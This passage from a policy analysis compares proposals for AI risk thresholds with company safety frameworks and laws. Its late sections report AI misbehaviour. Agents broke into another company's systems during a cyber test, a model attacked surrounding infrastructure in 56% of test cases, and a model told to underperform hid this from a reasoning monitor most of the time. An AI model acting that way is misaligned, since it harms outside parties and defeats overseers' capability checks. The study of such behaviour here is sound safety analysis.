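The Dutch formula gives a limit of 10^-15 per year for a catastrophe with a million deaths. Strong aversion to large accidents is reasonable, but for the worst AI scenarios it leads to limits so low that no existing method of estimating AI risk could show that a system met them.

### Whether other industries are a fair guide

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, held a session on thresholds. Participants came from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries, among others. The OECD's summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, reports doubts about the comparison with nuclear power and aviation, because frontier AI is so new and has so many uses.

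Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it. That is a fair answer to the complaint about novelty and supports GovAI's advice to start early, but it does not answer the complaint about generality. A reactor has one main purpose and sits in one place, while an AI model's risk depends on what millions of users try to do with it. AI regulators can therefore learn from other industries how to structure a limit, but those industries' numbers are much weaker evidence of what the level should be.

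### What experts thought

Schuett and co-authors at the OECD and Oxford surveyed experts on such proposals in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Participants rated 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though they could skip any of them and only 116 reached the end.

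| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should be used to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Breaching a risk threshold should not be part of a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| Stakeholder panels should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies should set them together | -0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | -0.42 |
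| Companies alone should set them now, but governments eventually | -1.03 |
| Companies alone should set them | -1.43 |

The experts agreed with GovAI that risk thresholds should play a part, but they had different priorities. In the main paper, GovAI prefers using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. The experts gave this use less than half the score they gave to using risk thresholds to inform deployment directly. They also did not endorse the paper's warning against strict rules. When asked whether such a rule should be avoided because risk estimates are unreliable, their average answer was zero, or exactly neutral. This statement was not among the five that divided experts most, so the average probably reflects lukewarm views more than two opposed camps.

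Private-sector participants agreed less than others with a similar statement, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds. Their average score was -0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. The difference matters because companies would have to do this work. But the private-sector group had at most about 25 people and was not limited to AI developers. The named participants include staff of Microsoft and Google, but also of the accounting firm PwC.

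Experts moderately supported basing the acceptable level on expert opinion (0.63), other industries' limits (0.61) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about using the risks people accept in daily life (-0.02). They agreed that limits from other industries might not apply to AI (0.82), so their support for using those limits was tentative.

The survey is not an independent test of GovAI's ideas. Schuett led it, the two GovAI papers on risk and compute thresholds helped shape the questionnaire, and Anderljung took part. More importantly, it had no question on whether thresholds are an appropriate tool, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied they are. The results are therefore better evidence of how experts would design thresholds than of whether they want them.

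In a public consultation on the OECD's website, one participant raised such a doubt, objecting that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" of harm. Of the 45 participants, 13 discussed risk thresholds, and 11 recommended the GovAI paper, more than any other source. The participants were not typical of the general public, since they included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, as well as Heim and Hooker, who had written opposing papers on compute thresholds.

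### Who should choose

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set the acceptable level of risk. A company earns the revenue from a model, while much of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk, so the company has a reason to set the limit too high. A regulator has better incentives and a public mandate. Until regulators set limits, Koessler and colleagues want companies to set their own, because that is better than having none.

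The survey only partly supports this. Experts disagreed with giving companies sole control more strongly than with any other statement in the questionnaire. They were nearly as opposed to leaving companies in sole charge until governments take over, which is close to the paper's interim plan. But they also leaned against governments acting alone, and preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected.

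This disagreement is smaller than it looks from the scores. Few regulators set limits without consulting anyone, and the paper suggests public consultations. Experts also wanted thresholds that government authorities could enforce (1.46), and a panel can't enforce a threshold unless a government gives it the power. As a workable compromise, a panel could recommend a limit and a regulator could adopt it, answer for it and enforce it.

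Experts were less keen on input from the public (0.66) than from academic and research institutions (1.43), and some doubted that the public had the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason to let specialists estimate the risk but a poor one to let them decide how much of it is acceptable, because expertise in AI gives no special authority over how to value lives or weigh harms against benefits. Participants at the Paris session raised a related concern, that precise probabilities can hide value judgements.

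National regulators also have a legitimacy problem. If an AI limit must cover harm anywhere in the world, most of the people at risk have no say over the regulator that sets it. In *AI risk thresholds*, published before the Paris summit, the think tank Centre for Future Generations urged governments to solve this by setting international thresholds together, starting with interim ones that experts could agree on quickly and refine later. However, its interim thresholds are defined by dangerous capabilities and an amount of training compute, so governments could adopt them without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

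## How company frameworks and laws compare with the proposal

By September 2024, four companies had published safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic. OpenAI's illustrates GovAI's complaint that companies neglected the likelihood of harm. If a model's abilities put it above the "Medium" level, OpenAI had to add safeguards that brought the risk back down to "Medium". But "Medium" described abilities, so an outsider could not tell how likely a disaster was at that level.

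GovAI's researchers then drew up a marking scheme for these documents. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) has seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators, and graders give each criterion a mark from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). Many of the indicators concern management, such as whether someone oversees the framework. Four bear most directly on thresholds:

- **Causal pathways:** is there a logical account of how following the framework would keep risk acceptable?
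- **Empirical evidence:** do experiments or case studies support that account?
- **Safety margins:** does the company act before a model reaches the dangerous level, or use stronger safeguards than that level requires?
- **Rationales:** does the company explain its choices, such as why certain safeguards are enough for a given capability?

A precise threshold can still do badly on these criteria. If a company set its threshold at an average virologist's score on an exam, anyone could check whether a model had crossed it. But the company would still have to explain how a model with that score could lead to attacks, and why the resulting risk is more than it should accept. The rubric doesn't require a numerical risk limit, though it mentions one as a possible addition. A company with a poor grade could see what to improve, but the rubric includes no sample commitments to show how.

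### What companies published after Seoul

SaferAI produced the most comprehensive grading of company frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

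Scores were especially poor on setting a risk tolerance, SaferAI's term for the most risk a company will accept. Every company scored below 10% except Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%), which at least described the harm they wanted to avoid. For misuse, xAI described more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI described death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the twelve companies gave an acceptable probability for such events or described how it had chosen its tolerance.

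Ten of the 12 companies also scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers' growing skills. In the invented example of a cyber risk limit, such a company would not notice a rise from 20 to 60 attacking groups.

SaferAI's benchmark is based on its own earlier proposal, which defines risk tolerance by probability and severity, so frameworks built around capability thresholds were bound to lose marks. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores measure written promises, not what companies do. These limitations don't affect the most important finding here, because anyone can check whether a document states an acceptable probability.

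The companies have a reasonable case for capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body quoted by Stelling and colleagues, describes the task as preparing for risks "that have not yet emerged". There are no past accidents from which to calculate the probability of such risks, but a company can already test a model for dangerous abilities. GovAI accepted this argument when it advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, though it disagreed with them about where those thresholds should come from.

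Companies can also ignore a risk because the evidence about its likelihood is weak. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, left autonomous and self-replicating AI out of its framework because it considered studies of their likelihood too immature. A company that set a risk limit first would have to decide what to do about a risk it couldn't estimate.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, came closest to the method GovAI recommended. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in at a large, well-protected company, then described scenarios that could produce each one and listed the capabilities that would enable those scenarios. This is how GovAI would derive a capability threshold, except that Meta set no limit on the likelihood of the outcome.

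According to the text GovAI quotes, a model reached Meta's "critical" threshold if a scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this wording might leave a model that made an attack ten times as likely below the threshold, because the attack could have happened anyway. An outcome-based threshold therefore specifies how bad the harm would be, but it is not yet a risk threshold.

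### Clauses about competitors

Meta's wording also means that its model may fall below the threshold if a competitor's model could help an attacker just as much, because Meta's model is then no longer essential to the attack. In October 2025, GovAI found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks considered competitors' models in some way when they assessed risk. The six were Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon.

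OpenAI attached the most conditions to lowering its safeguards. It had to rigorously confirm that another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a line that made its adoption of the framework's protocols depend on what others did, but it could still relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker protection.

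The 2024 paper warned that taking competitors' expected systems into account could make everyone reckless. GovAI's brief also examines when one company could safely copy another's weaker safeguards. For deliberate misuse, total risk stays the same only if attackers already know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Harm from accidents, such as bad health advice, instead grows with the number of people who use an unsafe model. For loss of control, two models that each have a 1% chance of causing disaster have an almost 2% chance between them if the chances are independent.

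A company would also need to know how good its competitor's safeguards are, and competitors often keep that secret. According to the brief, weakening a safeguard after acknowledging the danger could also expose a company to lawsuits. GovAI cites no case of a company using one of these clauses, so its argument is about what the clauses permit. Still, a company under commercial pressure could easily convince itself that the conditions hold.

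### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic had promised more than most companies. It described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept "risks below acceptable levels", which implied that it would pause if it could not provide those safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

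In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund give the company's two main reasons for changing its policy. The first is that if Anthropic paused while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The second is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

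Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a promise of Risk Reports every three to six months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, requires each report to analyse the risk that remains after safeguards, assess the overall level of risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high but goes ahead largely because its own contribution is small, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the report.

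Anthropic used to promise to keep risk below a limit it did not specify. It now promises to assess the risk without setting a limit, and decides whether the risk is worth taking after it has seen the result. GovAI's 2024 paper proposed that companies set limits in advance so that they would not make that decision after seeing the results.

The closest thing to a risk threshold in Anthropic's current policy is a recommendation for the whole industry. It recommends that developers of models that could help make chemical or biological weapons show that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. GovAI's template for a risk threshold has the same form but uses a number instead of "significantly". For novel weapons, Anthropic also specifies how severe the catastrophe would be, with consequences at least comparable to those of Covid-19. However, Anthropic does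 not commit to following these recommendations regardless of what competitors do.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version. They still think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have been a credible public warning, while a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but defended the release would attract less attention. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and since October 2024 the policy had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They concluded that being honest about this was better than making a promise the company would not keep, and they welcomed the Risk Reports.

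The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was less forgiving, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises many people relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund partly concede this, since Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding. Freund co-wrote the 2024 paper, so his support for the new version is notable, but it depends on the reports being candid. Anthropic writes the reports itself, and its policy guarantees an outside review only if a report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits important information. In other cases, the trust can request a review.

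Version 3.0 also changed that threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level at which a model could replace an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that level with a much higher one, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and acknowledged that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

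Each change may have good technical reasons. But GovAI preferred capability thresholds because companies could measure capabilities more reliably than risk, and that advantage has shrunk for AI research. With a stated risk limit, Anthropic could have argued that the higher threshold still kept risk within the limit, and outsiders could have judged that argument.

| Company and text | Severity of the harm | Acceptable likelihood | Role of competitors' models |
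|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | For novel weapons, comparable to Covid-19 or worse | No figure | It will match stronger safeguards in some cases; it may cite a small marginal risk to go ahead |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No figure | It may lower safeguards under strict conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe harm", undefined | No figure | It may relax security if public models are as capable and less secure |
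| Meta, February 2025 | Named outcomes, such as a break-in at a well-protected company | No figure | A model is "critical" only if the attack depends on it |

### What happened when models reached the thresholds

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That would answer GovAI's 2024 criticism. But OpenAI also says it estimates risks, where practicable, "using risk tiers", and the tiers describe what a model can do. In practice, it may still be presenting measurements of capability as estimates of risk.

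One feature of the tiers, their fixed baseline, suits GovAI's proposal. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic similarly measures a model's help with novel weapons against a world that had only the best AI models of 2023. The clauses about competitors can still weaken the safeguards that a threshold triggers.

The biggest test came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical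 capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had also stopped some training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was "Critical", and it released the model two days later. The threshold had changed what the company did, at considerable cost, without anyone publishing a probability of harm. This supports the case for capability thresholds, though the break-in had already given OpenAI a strong reason to slow down.

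The decision to release is harder to judge because OpenAI does not say in *Path to Astra* (2026) how likely a severe attack remains, or how likely one would have to be for the company to refuse to release the model. The company says that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and supports this with test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing their task, the predecessor tried in 56% of cases and Astra never did.

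A refusal rate is not enough to answer those questions. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 26 attempts would have a 90% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. OpenAI has further layers of protection, including classifiers and account monitoring, so the true risk may be far lower. Estimating it with a risk model would require figures for how many attackers there are, how persistent they are, and how often all the layers fail together.

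OpenAI's biological thresholds have a similar gap, because the marks they use compare the model with people and do not show where risk becomes unacceptable. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model's score on a virology test with that of roughly the 80th-percentile expert. Astra scored about 56%, and the expert 31%. Because Astra passed this mark and two of three others, OpenAI treated it as "High" as a precaution, which is the kind of safety margin that GovAI's rubric rewards.

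Anthropic's threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons works similarly. GovAI recounts that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before establishing whether the model needed them. The current policy requires Anthropic to keep protections at least that strong for models above the threshold, including filters that block dangerous requests and controls against theft. The threshold triggers these safeguards without a risk estimate. Anthropic must analyse the remaining risk in its Risk Reports, which it describes on its website as reports that "quantify risk", but the policy does not require a probability.

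Capability tests may also become less trustworthy. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time. The same monitor had caught the previous model nearly every time. Astra was following instructions, so the result is not evidence that it underperforms by choice. But if a model can hide an ability, a company that relies mainly on capability thresholds can fail to notice when the model crosses one. A risk threshold would not solve this problem, because risk estimates depend on the same tests.

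### Who sets the level in law

Lawmakers have begun to require safety frameworks but have mostly let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies some reason to keep the promises in their frameworks, but also a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

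Both Anthropic and OpenAI now have separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI says its document meets "baseline legal requirements" and leaves practices that go further to its voluntary framework. A regulator might therefore be unable to penalise a company for breaking the more demanding promises in its voluntary framework. Williams and Freund also count New York's RAISE Act among the laws that build on company frameworks.

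Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. The code goes further than the Seoul commitments, which let companies choose almost any kind of threshold.

OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both the European code and the Californian law. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in its voluntary framework. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", and that it documents why it considers a risk acceptable. Its rules for making that decision specify which harms count but give no acceptable probability for them.

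European law also hasn't settled whether a company may call a risk acceptable because a competitor's model is just as dangerous. GovAI concluded in 2025 that the EU's code of practice appears to allow comparisons with openly available models when a company decides how well to protect its model from theft. It found the rules unclear for safeguards against misuse and accidents.
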